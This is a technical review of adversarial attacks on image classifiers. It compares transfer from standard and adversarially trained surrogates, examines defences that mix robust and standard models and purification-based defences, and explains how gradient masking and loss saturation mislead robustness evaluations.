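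Transfer from standard surrogates is also a poor way to rank robust models. AutoAttack succeeds on 50.53 per cent of images against a robust ResNet-18 and 42.87 per cent against a larger WideResNet-50-2 with the same kind of training. Transferred MI-FGSM perturbations succeed at almost the same rate on both, 1.28 and 1.34 per cent.

### A smaller gradient and a different direction

To first order, the increase in the target's loss from a transferred perturbation depends on the length of the target's gradient and its cosine with the surrogate's gradient. Adversarial training can reduce both. A robust target has a smaller gradient, so even the best perturbation within the budget raises its loss less. Its gradient may also be poorly aligned with that of a standard surrogate, in which case most of the perturbation does little to raise the target's loss.

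*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) corrects for the target's own robustness by dividing the transfer success rate by the white-box success rate on the same target. With AutoAttack as the white-box attack, MI-FGSM's corrected rate is about 58 per cent on the standard ResNet-50, 3.8 per cent on the robust ResNet-50 and 2.2 per cent on Swin-L. From the standard to the robust ResNet-50, white-box success falls by a factor of 2.3 and transfer success by a factor of 34, so most of the fall in transfer success remains after the correction.

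However, the correction does not fully separate the two causes, because an error occurs only when the loss rises past a threshold. In the earlier example, a transferred step keeps 10 per cent of the white-box gain, and the threshold is a rise of 1.5. On a standard target with a white-box gain of 20, the transferred step raises the loss by 2, so both attacks succeed. On a robust target with a white-box gain of 2, the white-box attack still succeeds, but the transferred step raises the loss by only 0.2 and fails. The corrected success rate is therefore 100 per cent on the standard target and zero on the robust one, although the surrogate is equally similar to both. A transferred step would have to keep three-quarters of the white-box gain to cause an error on the robust target.

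Changing the surrogate avoids this problem because the target and its gradient stay the same. Djilani and colleagues replaced a standard WideResNet-101-2 with a robust network of the same architecture. For BASES and TREMBA, the robust surrogates also included a Swin-B, a smaller relative of Swin-L. Each cell below gives the success rate with standard surrogates, then with robust ones.

| Attack | Standard ResNet-50 | Robust ResNet-18 | Robust Swin-L |
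|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 51.62% → 15.96% | 0.98% → 12.44% | 0.51% → 8.94% |
| GHOST | 49.36% → 17.95% | 1.13% → 14.15% | 0.53% → 8.16% |
| BASES | 81.08% → 17.94% | 2.36% → 11.95% | 1.26% → 12.55% |
| LGV | 87.39% → 81.34% | 2.17% → 2.78% | 1.10% → 1.57% |

On Swin-L, the robust surrogate made GHOST 15 times as successful and MI-FGSM 17 times as successful. The increase for BASES is harder to interpret because BASES also uses the target's outputs, and because the researchers who trained Swin-L also trained the Swin-B in the robust group. Neither advantage applies to GHOST or MI-FGSM, which used one convolutional network to attack a transformer and sent the target no queries.

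The results depend on how well the surrogate matches the target. A robust surrogate usually has a smoother loss as well as a different gradient direction, and smoothness can help transfer by itself. But if smoothness explained the results, the robust surrogate should also have worked better on the standard ResNet-50, where its success rate was lower for all 11 attacks, by 35 percentage points on average.

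The results for LGV support this interpretation. Djilani and colleagues found that LGV's extra training at a high learning rate reduced the robust surrogate's robust accuracy to zero, whereas the variants that GHOST creates from the same network kept an average robust accuracy of 51.54 per cent. Without its robustness, the LGV surrogate behaved like a standard model, and its attacks often succeeded against the standard ResNet-50 but almost never against the robust targets.

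Djilani and colleagues also found, on 1,000 ImageNet images, that the gradients of robust targets had higher cosine similarity with those of robust surrogates than with those of standard ones, even when the architectures and sizes were very different. Wang, Zheng and colleagues report the same pattern in attack success. Perturbations transferred weakly between standard and robust models of the same architecture, and could transfer better between robust models of different architectures.

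The target's smaller gradient still limits the attack. With robust surrogates, no attack fooled Swin-L on more than 12.55 per cent of images, less than half of AutoAttack's rate. Yet many of the perturbations that standard surrogates miss are fairly easy to find. Square, a query attack that tries random square-shaped changes and needs no surrogate, succeeded on 16.05 per cent of images against the robust ResNet-50 and 8.65 per cent against Swin-L, with at most 1,000 queries per image. These rates are about four to seven times the best achieved with standard surrogates.

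### Defences that mix a robust and a standard model

One of the targets that Djilani and colleagues tested combines the outputs of two large networks, a ConvNeXtV2-L and a Swin-L, one trained adversarially and the other in the ordinary way. The mixture is meant to keep the standard network's accuracy on unaltered images without losing the robust network's protection. It ranked second on the leaderboard and works well against AutoAttack, which succeeded on 25.48 per cent of images, slightly fewer than for Swin-L alone.

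Transfer attacks from standard surrogates succeeded more often against the mixture than against Swin-L. MI-FGSM fooled the mixture on 2.03 per cent of images and Swin-L on 0.56 per cent, while BASES fooled the mixture on 4.77 per cent and Swin-L on 1.26 per cent. Seven of the twelve attacks that use surrogates even succeeded more often against the mixture than against the robust ResNet-50, although AutoAttack fools that ResNet-50 far more often than it fools the mixture.

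Djilani and colleagues suggest that the defence's standard network is responsible, because it resembles the attackers' surrogates. Suppose there are two classes, and the defence simply averages the probabilities from its standard and robust networks. If a transferred perturbation makes the standard network give the wrong class a probability of 0.95, the average will be higher for the wrong class whenever the robust network gives the right class less than 0.95. A robust network that gives the right class 0.90 would classify the image correctly on its own, but the mixture gets it wrong. The real defence transforms the outputs before combining them, and the low success rates suggest that the robust network usually determines the result.

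Perturbations transferred from standard surrogates hardly affect a purely robust model, but they can still fool the standard network in a mixture of a robust and a standard network. A white-box test doesn't reveal this weakness. AutoAttack can fool a standard network on almost any image, so the mixture's score mainly reflects how often the robust network's output overrides a standard output that is already wrong.

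The tests with robust surrogates fit this explanation. The mixture became a harder target than Swin-L for both MI-FGSM and GHOST. MI-FGSM succeeded on 7.59 per cent of images against the mixture and 8.94 per cent against Swin-L, while GHOST succeeded on 6.69 and 8.16 per cent. For LGV, whose surrogate had lost its robustness, the mixture remained the easier target, with a success rate of 4.90 per cent, compared with 1.57 per cent for Swin-L.

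### When robust models attack each other

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, report much higher transfer rates between robust models. They adversarially trained 36 architectures and compared them with standard versions. They tested transfer from four small surrogate architectures to eight larger targets, each in a standard and a robust version, using 2,000 ImageNet images and a perturbation budget of 16/255. Their attack, MIG, adds momentum to integrated gradients. At each step it averages gradients over 20 versions of the image, from nearly black to full brightness, and weights the average by pixel value.

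Awad and colleagues report the targets' accuracy under attack. These figures are hard to interpret without the targets' clean accuracy, so the following table adds it, averaged over the eight targets of each kind.

| Surrogate and target | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Points lost | Share of clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard to standard | 78.3% | 32.88% | 45.4 | 58% |
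| Standard to robust | 64.3% | 48.09% | 16.2 | 25% |
| Robust to standard | 78.3% | 26.58% | 51.7 | 66% |
| Robust to robust | 64.3% | 13.16% | 51.2 | 80% |

Robust surrogates lowered the accuracy of robust and standard targets by about the same number of points. This was a larger share of the robust targets' accuracy, which was 14 points lower before the attack. Awad and colleagues treat the robust targets' remaining accuracy of 13.16 per cent as a sign that robust surrogates damage robust targets even more than standard targets, but that figure partly reflects the lower starting accuracy. Standard surrogates left robust targets with 48.09 per cent accuracy, but about 36 of the 52 points of error were there before the attack.

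Clean accuracy doesn't affect comparisons between surrogates on the same targets. Replacing standard surrogates with robust ones lowered the robust targets' accuracy from 48.09 to 13.16 per cent. This is consistent with Djilani and colleagues' finding that a robust target is much easier to fool with perturbations made on a robust surrogate.

The size of the effect depends on a very large test budget. Awad and colleagues trained their robust models at only 2/255 but ran the transfer attack at 16/255. They used free adversarial training, which saves computation by obtaining the weight and input gradients from a single backward pass. In white-box tests with 20 steps of PGD, none of the 36 models kept more than 13 per cent accuracy at 5/255, so they had little robustness left at 16/255. The results therefore do not show that most transferred perturbations succeed within the budget a model was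 trained to resist. Djilani and colleagues tested much stronger defences at 4/255, and most attacks that used robust surrogates succeeded on 5 to 15 per cent of images.

Even between robust models, perturbations transferred better when the surrogate and target had similar architectures. Perturbations from robust convolutional surrogates reduced the average accuracy of robust convolutional targets to 9 per cent, while those from a robust ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, reduced it to 24 per cent. Perturbations from the same ViT-Tiny reduced a larger robust transformer's accuracy from 68.15 to 6.90 per cent.

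Awad and colleagues think that robust models share weaknesses because they learn similar, meaningful features. For a picture of an ostrich, they used integrated gradients to estimate which pixels a DenseNet-121 relied on. The robust version relied on the head, body and legs, while the standard version relied on feather texture and patches of background. This fits the finding by Ilyas and colleagues that networks share predictive patterns in the data. An attack on a bird's outline should affect any model that relies on that outline. But maps of the pixels a network relies on cannot show which features a perturbation changes in the target. The robust models also shared a training method, which could make their gradients similar for other reasons.

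### What success at 16/255 measures

Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that tests at 16/255 can exaggerate transfer. A perturbation of that size may damage the image enough to confuse many models, even if their gradients have nothing in common. They prefer untargeted attacks at 4/255, or targeted attacks at 16/255, because general damage is unlikely to make a model predict one particular wrong class. They also count only images that every model in the comparison classifies correctly before the attack.

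A pattern in the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, a different group, fits this concern. Three attacks using the same four surrogates at 16/255 had success rates of 65.3, 9.9 and 67.4 per cent on a standard Swin transformer. On an adversarially trained model, their rates were 43.4, 41.6 and 43.8 per cent. If the attacks were finding directions that the robust model was sensitive to, one would expect the second attack to do clearly worse than the others here too. The nearly constant rate suggests that many of the successes came from general damage to the images, or from images that the robust model misclassified anyway.

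Awad and colleagues did not test random noise of the same size, so some of the 16 points that robust targets lost to perturbations from standard surrogates may reflect damage that any noise of that size would do. Such damage can't explain why the same targets lost 51 points to perturbations from robust surrogates, since both sets of perturbations had the same size limit.

### Slightly robust surrogates

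Making a surrogate robust need not reduce transfer to standard models. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) used ten versions of ResNet-50 as surrogates, one trained ordinarily and nine trained adversarially at Euclidean radii from 0.01 to 5. They ran targeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, with 300 steps and a max-norm limit of 16/255. The attacks used momentum, random image resizing and gradient smoothing. The table gives the share of images that standard targets assigned to the attacker's chosen class. CLIP is a model trained to match images with captions.

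| Surrogate's training radius | Eight convolutional networks, average | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 43.2% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 72.6% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| 1 | 57.4% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

A perturbation with an L2 radius of 0.1, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an image, changes each value by about 0.07/255, far less than the smallest step an 8-bit image can store. Yet training the surrogate against perturbations this small raised the success rate of transferred attacks on the vision transformer ViT from 3.9 to 33.4 per cent. For convolutional targets, success peaked at about this radius and declined as the surrogate became more robust.

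The best radius also depended on the attack's loss. The figures above used a loss that directly raises the score of the chosen class. With cross-entropy, the average over the convolutional targets was 12.8 per cent for the standard surrogate, 53.5 per cent at a radius of 0.1 and 61.2 per cent at a radius of 1.

Springer and colleagues tested whether slightly robust networks share more features with other networks. They perturbed one image until its features in the surrogate's second-to-last layer resembled those of a second image, then measured how similar the two images' features were in another network. In VGG-16, the average cosine similarity was 0.333 with a standard surrogate, 0.528 with a surrogate trained at a radius of 0.1, 0.383 at a radius of 3 and 0.333 at a radius of 5. In ViT, it was 0.066 with the standard surrogate, peaked at 0.206 and fell to 0.086 at a radius of 5. Perturbations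 from slightly robust surrogates thus made the two images' features much more similar in other networks than perturbations from standard or very robust surrogates did.

Springer and colleagues suspect that very robust networks ignore many of the fragile features that standard networks use. An attack computed on a very robust surrogate would then not target those features, making it less effective against a standard network. If they are right, attacks on robust targets should also need robust surrogates, and their results agree. Against networks trained at a radius of 3, targeted perturbations from a standard surrogate did not transfer, but success rose substantially as the surrogate became more robust.

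### The trade-off between smoothness and similarity

In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang and colleagues attribute the rise and fall in transfer to a trade-off. Adversarial training makes the surrogate smoother, but it also makes its gradients less similar to those of a standard target.

They derive the effect on smoothness by writing the adversarial loss as the ordinary loss plus the largest rise within the budget. If the image is at a local minimum of the loss, the first-order part of that rise is zero, and a perturbation of length ‖δ‖ can raise the loss by about

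½ · σ · ‖δ‖²

where σ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. Training that keeps this rise small therefore also keeps curvature small, and a larger training budget adds more weight to the penalty. The derivation is only a guide, because an image with a non-zero input gradient isn't at a local minimum.

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, as expected, curvature falls steeply at small training budgets and then levels off, while gradient similarity declines gradually over the whole range. A small training budget therefore increases smoothness a lot and reduces similarity only slightly, while a larger one reduces similarity further and adds almost no smoothness.

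Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss of similarity to the training data. Adversarial examples lie partly outside the set of natural-looking images, so a network that trains on them learns from a different distribution than a standard target does. This is a conjecture, but they also found that other changes to the data, such as Mixup, reduce similarity, which supports it. The conjecture is compatible with the idea that robust networks ignore fragile features, since training on adversarial examples could teach them to do so.

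The trade-off also explains why simply ranking surrogates by robustness may not be useful. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranks 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, divides them into ten groups and compares each group's robustness with how well its perturbations transfer. The correlations for different attacks ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, and the paper concludes that a surrogate's robustness is not a significant factor.

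That conclusion applies only to differences among defended models, so it does not conflict with the large gap between standard and robust surrogates. The test may also have had little power. If each correlation rests on ten group averages, it would need to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. A correlation can also miss a relationship in which transfer first rises and then falls.

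### Why two studies disagree about standard targets

Djilani et al. and Awad et al. agree that robust surrogates work better than standard ones against robust targets, but their results conflict for standard targets. There, Djilani et al. found robust surrogates 35 points less successful on average, while Awad et al. found that they lowered accuracy by a further 6 points. The studies differ in their budgets, attacks, architectures and the strength of the surrogates' training.

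The tests by Zhang and colleagues show how much the attack budget can matter. They used PGD to compare a standard and an adversarially trained surrogate on four standard targets. The averages for ImageNette are:

| Attack budget | Standard surrogate | Adversarially trained surrogate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 11.3% | 16.6% | +5.3 points |
| 8/255 | 27.1% | 58.1% | +31.0 points |
| 16/255 | 59.1% | 97.1% | +38.0 points |

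A larger budget lets the attack move further from the original image, so irregularities in a standard surrogate's loss are more likely to misdirect it. This would make a smooth surrogate more valuable at 16/255 than at 4/255. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained surrogate was 5.4 points worse than the standard one against DenseNet-121 at 4/255 and equally good at 16/255, though both reached 98.6 per cent at the larger budget. The difference in budget therefore favours robust surrogates in the study by Awad and colleagues. But the first row of the table shows that a small budget alone doesn't make robust surrogates 35 points worse.

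Most of the disagreement more likely comes from how strongly the surrogates were trained. The four robust surrogates in *Defense That Attacks* kept between 7 and 14 per cent accuracy under 20 steps of PGD at 4/255, while the variants GHOST made from the robust surrogate of Djilani and colleagues kept 51.54 per cent under AutoAttack, a stronger test. Under the trade-off Zhang and colleagues describe, a surrogate trained that strongly would have lost much more gradient similarity to a standard target.

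The results of Springer and colleagues allow a rough check, since their budget was also 16/255. Awad and colleagues trained at 2/255, and a perturbation that changes every value by that amount has a Euclidean length of about 3. When Springer and colleagues trained a robust surrogate at a Euclidean radius of 3, the features in 8 of the 12 target networks responded more strongly to its perturbations than to those from the standard surrogate. At a radius of 5, only 5 did. It is therefore plausible that the surrogates of Awad and colleagues have a small advantage and that surrogates trained at larger budgets have a disadvantage. The two kinds of budget are not equivalent, however, because a Euclidean budget also permits large changes to a few pixels.

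The size of the gap between robust and standard surrogates depends on the attack. In tests by Djilani and colleagues, robust surrogates were 6 points worse than standard ones with LGV, 36 points worse with MI-FGSM and 63 points worse with BASES. They did not test MIG, so its contribution is unknown. But robust surrogates did no better than standard ones against the standard target with any of the 11 attacks they tested, so MIG would have to be unusual to reverse the result by itself.

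Similar architectures can also favour standard surrogates. For most of their attacks, Djilani and colleagues used a WideResNet-101-2 against a ResNet-50, which belongs to the same family. In the tests by Awad and colleagues, robust surrogates lost their advantage in three pairs of closely related networks. The table gives the accuracies that the standard targets kept for these pairs and for MobileNetV2, so lower means a more successful attack:

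| Surrogate and standard target | Standard surrogate | Robust surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 to DenseNet-201 | 8.45% | 11.95% |
| EfficientNet-B0 to EfficientNet-B7 | 14.35% | 22.90% |
| ViT-Tiny to ViT-Base | 33.90% | 39.45% |
| MobileNetV2 to MobileNetV3-Large | 21.30% | 11.05% |
| MobileNetV2 to all eight targets, average | 40.0% | 28.2% |

Two networks of the same family probably share fragile features that a robust surrogate does not use. MobileNetV2 is an exception, since its robust version was the better surrogate even against MobileNetV3-Large, which is from the same family. Awad and colleagues note that MobileNetV3 also borrows from EfficientNet, which may make it less similar to MobileNetV2.

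No experiment varies all these factors one at a time. A direct test would use the strongly robust WideResNet-101-2 at 16/255 and the weakly robust networks of Awad and colleagues at 4/255 against the same standard targets. *Defense That Attacks* implies that attackers should choose a robust surrogate when the target is unknown. Until someone runs the direct test, that advice is safe only for surrogates with mild adversarial training, and even those may do badly against a strongly robust target.

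### Transfer between purification defences

Purification defences, like adversarial training, can have variants that share weaknesses. Purification leaves the classifier unchanged and tries to remove the perturbation before classification, for example by blurring or compressing the image, or by adding noise and reconstructing the image with a diffusion model. Many of these steps are random or have no usable gradient, which makes a white-box attack difficult.

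Wang, Zheng and colleagues attacked eight purification defences with perturbations computed on a ninth. This surrogate used DDIM, a diffusion method that is practical to differentiate. Computing gradients through most other diffusion purifiers tends to require more memory than is available. They ran PGD on the combined purifier and classifier, averaging the loss over several random runs. With perturbations limited to 4/255, the attack succeeded on an average of 80.4 per cent of images when other purifiers replaced DDIM.

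This success rate is much higher than those against adversarially trained models, but the attacker had a major advantage because the surrogate and the target used the same classifier and differed only in the purifier. The test therefore shows that keeping the purifier secret gives little protection if the attacker has the classifier. It didn't measure how often the attack would succeed when both the classifier and the purifier are unknown.

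Wang, Zheng and colleagues reply that a shared classifier does not guarantee transfer, because perturbations made through weak purifiers transferred poorly to stronger diffusion purifiers. The choice of surrogate purifier therefore matters, but the classifiers used with these purifiers need not have been adversarially trained, and a standard classifier is easy to fool if a perturbation remains after purification.

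## What does a failed gradient attack show about a defended model?

When an attack that uses the defended model's own gradients fails, either no perturbation within the budget would fool the model or the search missed one that would. The failure alone doesn't show which. Using the model's own gradients does avoid one problem with transferred perturbations, which can fail because the surrogate differs from the target. If the attack succeeds, anyone can confirm the weakness by running the model on the perturbed image.

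### Attacks and proofs

For a linear classifier with two classes, the upper bound on robust accuracy from an attack and the lower bound from a certified method are equal. No perturbation can move the score by more than ε‖w‖₁, so an image is safe if the classifier gets it right by more than that, and otherwise one FGSM step finds the error.

Networks rarely allow such an exact answer. A simple way to certify a network is to calculate, layer by layer, the range of values each unit can take when the input varies within the budget. Suppose an input value x can lie anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1, and two ReLUs compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x). The network classifies the image correctly as long as the two outputs add up to less than 0.15. Each output can reach 0.1, so the method bounds their sum at 0.2 and cannot certify the image. But the two outputs are never positive at the same time, so their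 sum never exceeds 0.1. The image is safe even though the proof failed, so a failed proof is not evidence of weakness.

Randomised smoothing offers a different certificate. The model classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. If one class wins by a wide enough margin, no small shift of the image can change the result, apart from sampling error in the vote. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, credits Cohen and others with establishing this method for Euclidean perturbations. The guarantee is much weaker under the max norm. On a CIFAR-10 image, a certified Euclidean radius of 0.5 covers all max-norm perturbations only up to about 2.3/255. Certificates also depend on correct software, and Talluri notes that the SoundnessBench test suite revealed bugs in three established verification programs.

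### How gradients become uninformative

Gradient masking explains many early claims of robustness. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described it in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). Talluri counts seven defences that they broke from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, while *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts eight. The same faults recur in newer defences.

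Some defences include a step that has no useful derivative. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel value to the nearest tenth, and the loss rises by 5 for every unit of the rounded value. A pixel at 0.43 still rounds to 0.4 after a tiny change, so its gradient is zero and a sign step doesn't move it. Attackers usually get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real defence forwards but substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Here, the approximation can simply leave the pixel value unchanged, which gives a gradient of 5. With a budget of 0.03, the attack moves the pixel to 0.46, which rounds to 0.5 and raises the loss by 0.5. Without the defence, the same change would have raised the loss by 0.15.

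Guo and others presented JPEG compression as an effective defence, but Shin and Song later bypassed it with a differentiable version of JPEG, as Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) recount in *Keep It Real*. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, discuss k-WTA, a defence that keeps only the largest activations in a layer. They report that its selection step turned out to obscure the gradients.

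Other defences add noise or transform the image at random. The gradient then changes from run to run, so attackers average it over many runs, a method known as expectation over transformation. Evaluators also need to test each perturbed image more than once. If an image fools the model in 30 per cent of runs, the model will pass a single test 70 per cent of the time, but an attacker who can submit the image ten times has a 97 per cent chance of at least one success.

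Long computations can make a gradient attack fail because the gradient is a product of the derivatives of all the steps. If each of 100 steps multiplies it by 0.8, it shrinks to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its size, and if each multiplies it by 1.2, it grows about 83 million times. A sign attack uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so shrinking alone doesn't harm it until an entry becomes too small to store. An entry of 1 that halves at every step becomes zero in 32-bit arithmetic after 150 steps, though rounding errors can make its sign wrong long before that.

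### Confident models and vanishing cross-entropy gradients

A model can also lose its gradient without any defence, simply by being very confident. Write z for the class scores (logits) and p for the predicted probabilities. The input gradient of the cross-entropy is

∇ₓL = Σ pᵢ ∇ₓ(zᵢ − z_y), summed over the wrong classes i

Each term in the gradient is the direction that raises one wrong class's score relative to the correct one, multiplied by that wrong class's probability. As the model becomes more confident, these probabilities approach zero and the gradient shrinks with them. In exact arithmetic, the sign step would still work.

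*Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025) shows how limited numerical precision can stop a gradient attack on classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. For one mark, a ResNet-20 gave the two classes scores of 49.2 and −48.6, a gap that puts the probability of the wrong class at about 3 × 10⁻⁴³. Ordinary 32-bit numbers keep full precision only down to about 10⁻³⁸, and the computation returned zero. This made the whole input gradient zero, so a sign step could not change the image. For a similar-looking mark with a score gap of 36.6, the probability was 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ and the gradient was not zero.

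Precision starts to fail much earlier, once the gap exceeds about 17, because a straightforward 32-bit calculation then rounds the probability of the correct class to exactly 1. The gradient keeps the part that raises the wrong class's score but loses the part that lowers the correct class's score, so it can point in a poor direction even when it isn't zero.

Attackers can avoid the problem by maximising the difference between the highest wrong score and the correct score. The gradient of this difference contains no probability, so a large gap does not shrink it. Croce and Hein's version, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), also divides by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so a defence cannot weaken the attack by multiplying all its scores by a constant. Mahmood and colleagues left out the division because ballot classifiers have only two classes, and therefore no third-highest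 score.

They compared the two losses in the same attack, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. They trained some models only on clearly blank or filled bubbles and others on a set that also included artificial borderline marks. The attacks always started from clear bubbles. The table shows robust accuracy at four budgets.

| Model and training images | Loss | 8/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
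|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, clear marks | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-20, clear marks | Score difference | 100% | 99.5% | 50.0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, with borderline marks | Cross-entropy | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| ResNet-20, with borderline marks | Score difference | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VGG-16, with borderline marks | Cross-entropy | 100% | 49.2% | 0% | 45.3% |
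| VGG-16, with borderline marks | Score difference | 100% | 49.5% | 0% | 0% |

At 255/255, the attacker can replace a blank bubble with a picture of a filled one, so the 100 per cent in the first row cannot be real robustness. In a separate test on 1,000 clear bubbles, the same kind of ResNet-20 had a zero gradient at the first step every time, but at 8/255 it also withstood the score-difference attack. An attack's failure is uninformative when the gradient is masked, though the model may still be robust at some budgets.

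The neural networks that Biggio and colleagues attacked in 2013 had no defence, and their scores were almost flat far from the decision boundary. Mahmood and colleagues nevertheless believe that nobody had seen gradient masking in undefended models before their work.

In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) keep the cross-entropy but first rescale the scores z to tz/Δ. Here Δ is the current gap between the two highest scores, and the attack treats it as a constant. With t = 1, the gap of 97.8 between the ballot scores would become 1, and the wrong class would have a probability of 27 per cent. An earlier method by two of the researchers used t = 1 throughout. The new one recalculates t before each step to make the main part of the gradient as large as possible relative to the worst rounding error. With two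 classes, the best t before the attack succeeds is about 1.28.

In tests with 100 steps of PGD, rescaling had the largest effect on neural level sets, a CIFAR-10 defence. At 8/255, the defended model kept 79.12 per cent accuracy against ordinary cross-entropy, 40.12 per cent against the rescaled version and 40.07 per cent against a score difference. AutoAttack, which takes at least 4,900 steps, lowered accuracy to 39.77 per cent. An evaluator who relied on cross-entropy would have reported almost twice the model's robustness. For most of the other CIFAR-10 models, rescaling lowered robust accuracy by two to three points. Choosing t at each step rarely improved on t = 1 by more than 0.1 points.

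Floating-point error may not explain all of this improvement, because rescaling also changes how much weight each wrong class gets, which would alter the attack's direction even in exact arithmetic. Running the cross-entropy attack with 64-bit numbers would help separate the two effects. A better loss does not fix every failed attack. One CIFAR-10 network kept 47.05 per cent accuracy against the rescaled loss but only 39.76 per cent under AutoAttack. Cross-entropy also did slightly better than both score-difference losses on all five MNIST models, so avoiding it does not always help.

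### Warning signs

Evaluators can often detect gradient masking by comparing attacks. PGD with enough steps should do at least as much damage as FGSM, because it can reach any point FGSM can and corrects its direction on the way. If FGSM does more damage, PGD's later gradients probably point away from damaging perturbations, unless the step size is badly chosen.

A transfer or query attack should not beat a white-box attack, because an attacker who can read the model's gradients can also run attacks that don't use them. When it does, as with the ImageNet networks trained on one-step attacks, the white-box search has missed perturbations that exist. If even random search, which is inefficient with thousands of input values, finds errors that a gradient attack misses, the gradients are of little use to the attack.

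Robust accuracy also can't rise as the budget grows, because a larger budget permits every perturbation that a smaller one does. Yet the VGG-16 ballot classifier's accuracy under the cross-entropy attack rose from zero at 64/255 to 45.3 per cent at 255/255. A budget that covers the whole pixel range should bring accuracy to zero, or at least to the level of a classifier that gives every image the same answer.

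In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) report that kernel machines, which classify an image by its similarity to each training image, are naturally more robust than neural networks. On KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, one kernel machine kept 73.4 per cent accuracy at a perturbation size of 40/255, while an adversarially trained convolutional network kept 28.0 per cent.

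They also checked for masking with SPSA, an attack that perturbs the input at random and estimates the gradient from the changes in the loss. They applied it to random-feature classifiers, which approximate a kernel machine with many random waves. SPSA was weaker than the white-box attacks on classifiers based on a Gaussian kernel, as expected, but much stronger than them on classifiers based on a Laplacian kernel. One of the Laplacian classifiers also kept high accuracy under white-box attacks at very large budgets, which is a second warning sign of masking.

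Yadav and colleagues attribute the difference to the extremely high frequencies of some waves in the Laplacian version. Differentiating a wave multiplies its amplitude by its frequency. In the function cos(x) + 0.1 cos(1000x), the second wave is a tenth as tall as the first, but its maximum slope is 100 times as steep. The gradient therefore mostly reflects the second wave, while SPSA compares points some distance apart and can pick up the larger trend.

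They conclude that the Gaussian classifiers have no gradient masking, but SPSA cannot establish that because, like all their other attacks, it used the cross-entropy loss. If a model is so confident that its loss rounds to zero, the differences that SPSA measures also round to zero. The score-difference loss that exposed the ballot classifiers would be a useful test for the kernel machines.

### What many random starts can show

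The best-known evidence that gradient search works well on adversarially trained networks comes from Mądry and colleagues, who restarted PGD from 100,000 random points and found that the final losses were similar. If a few easily reached perturbations had produced much higher losses, some of the searches should have found them. Later attacks mostly support this conclusion, since AutoAttack lowered the measured robust accuracy of such a network by only a few points.

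However, 100,000 points cover almost none of the space around a CIFAR-10 image. A region that leads to a much higher loss could span 99 per cent of the permitted range of each of the 3,072 input values and still contain only about 4 in 10¹⁴ of all possible starting points. The experiment therefore shows which losses gradient search tends to reach, but it cannot rule out a worse perturbation elsewhere in the budget.

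Similar final losses across restarts also don't show robustness on their own. On the ballot classifier with zero gradients, a thousand searches might all stay near their starting points and end with a loss close to zero. Agreement between restarts is reassuring only if the attack raises the loss substantially and the other checks show nothing suspicious.

### AutoAttack's four parts

Croce and Hein chose AutoAttack's four attacks so that one fault in the gradients would not defeat the whole evaluation.

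| Attack | How it searches | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | PGD on the cross-entropy, with a step size that adapts to progress | A badly chosen step size |
| APGD-DLR | The same search on the scaled score difference | Saturated cross-entropy and rescaled scores |
| FAB | Treats the decision boundary as locally flat and looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses it | Dependence on a particular loss |
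| Square | Random square-shaped changes, guided only by the model's scores | Uninformative gradients |

When Croce and Hein tested models with AutoAttack, almost all had lower robust accuracy than reported, often by more than ten percentage points. A 2026 comparison by Gonçalves and colleagues shows why an ordinary PGD test is still not enough. They added various defence modules to an adversarially trained ResNet-18, including their own module, A3, which rescales the activations inside the network. They then tested the defended models on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255.

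| Defence | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 47.51% | 44.28% |
| With CAS | 48.93% | 43.40% |
| With CIFS | 49.45% | 43.65% |
| With A3 | 57.01% | 47.28% |

All three modules improve on adversarial training alone under PGD, but under AutoAttack two of them make the network slightly less robust, and A3's benefit falls from 9.5 to 3.0 points. The researchers designed A3 to be differentiable to avoid obscuring the gradients, but a differentiable model can still have gradients that PGD uses poorly. Much of the difference depends on the attack's loss, since an attack on score differences lowered A3's accuracy to 52.33 per cent.

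AutoAttack can overestimate robustness too. Talluri describes work by Guo and others on imbalanced gradients, where one term of the loss has a much larger gradient than another and dominates the direction of the attack. If the gradient of the correct class's score is a hundred times larger than that of the wrong class's score, the attack will do almost nothing to raise the wrong class's score, even if that would be the easier way to cause an error. The attack by Guo and others treats the terms separately, and it did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences.

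### Attacks built for one defence

Because AutoAttack runs the same procedure on every model, it cannot work around a fault specific to one of them. In an adaptive evaluation, the evaluator studies how the defence works, replaces the steps that block the gradient and changes the loss to suit. Carlini and colleagues list papers that broke ten defences in 2017, thirteen in 2020 and nine in 2022, and count more than thirty published defences that failed under later analysis.

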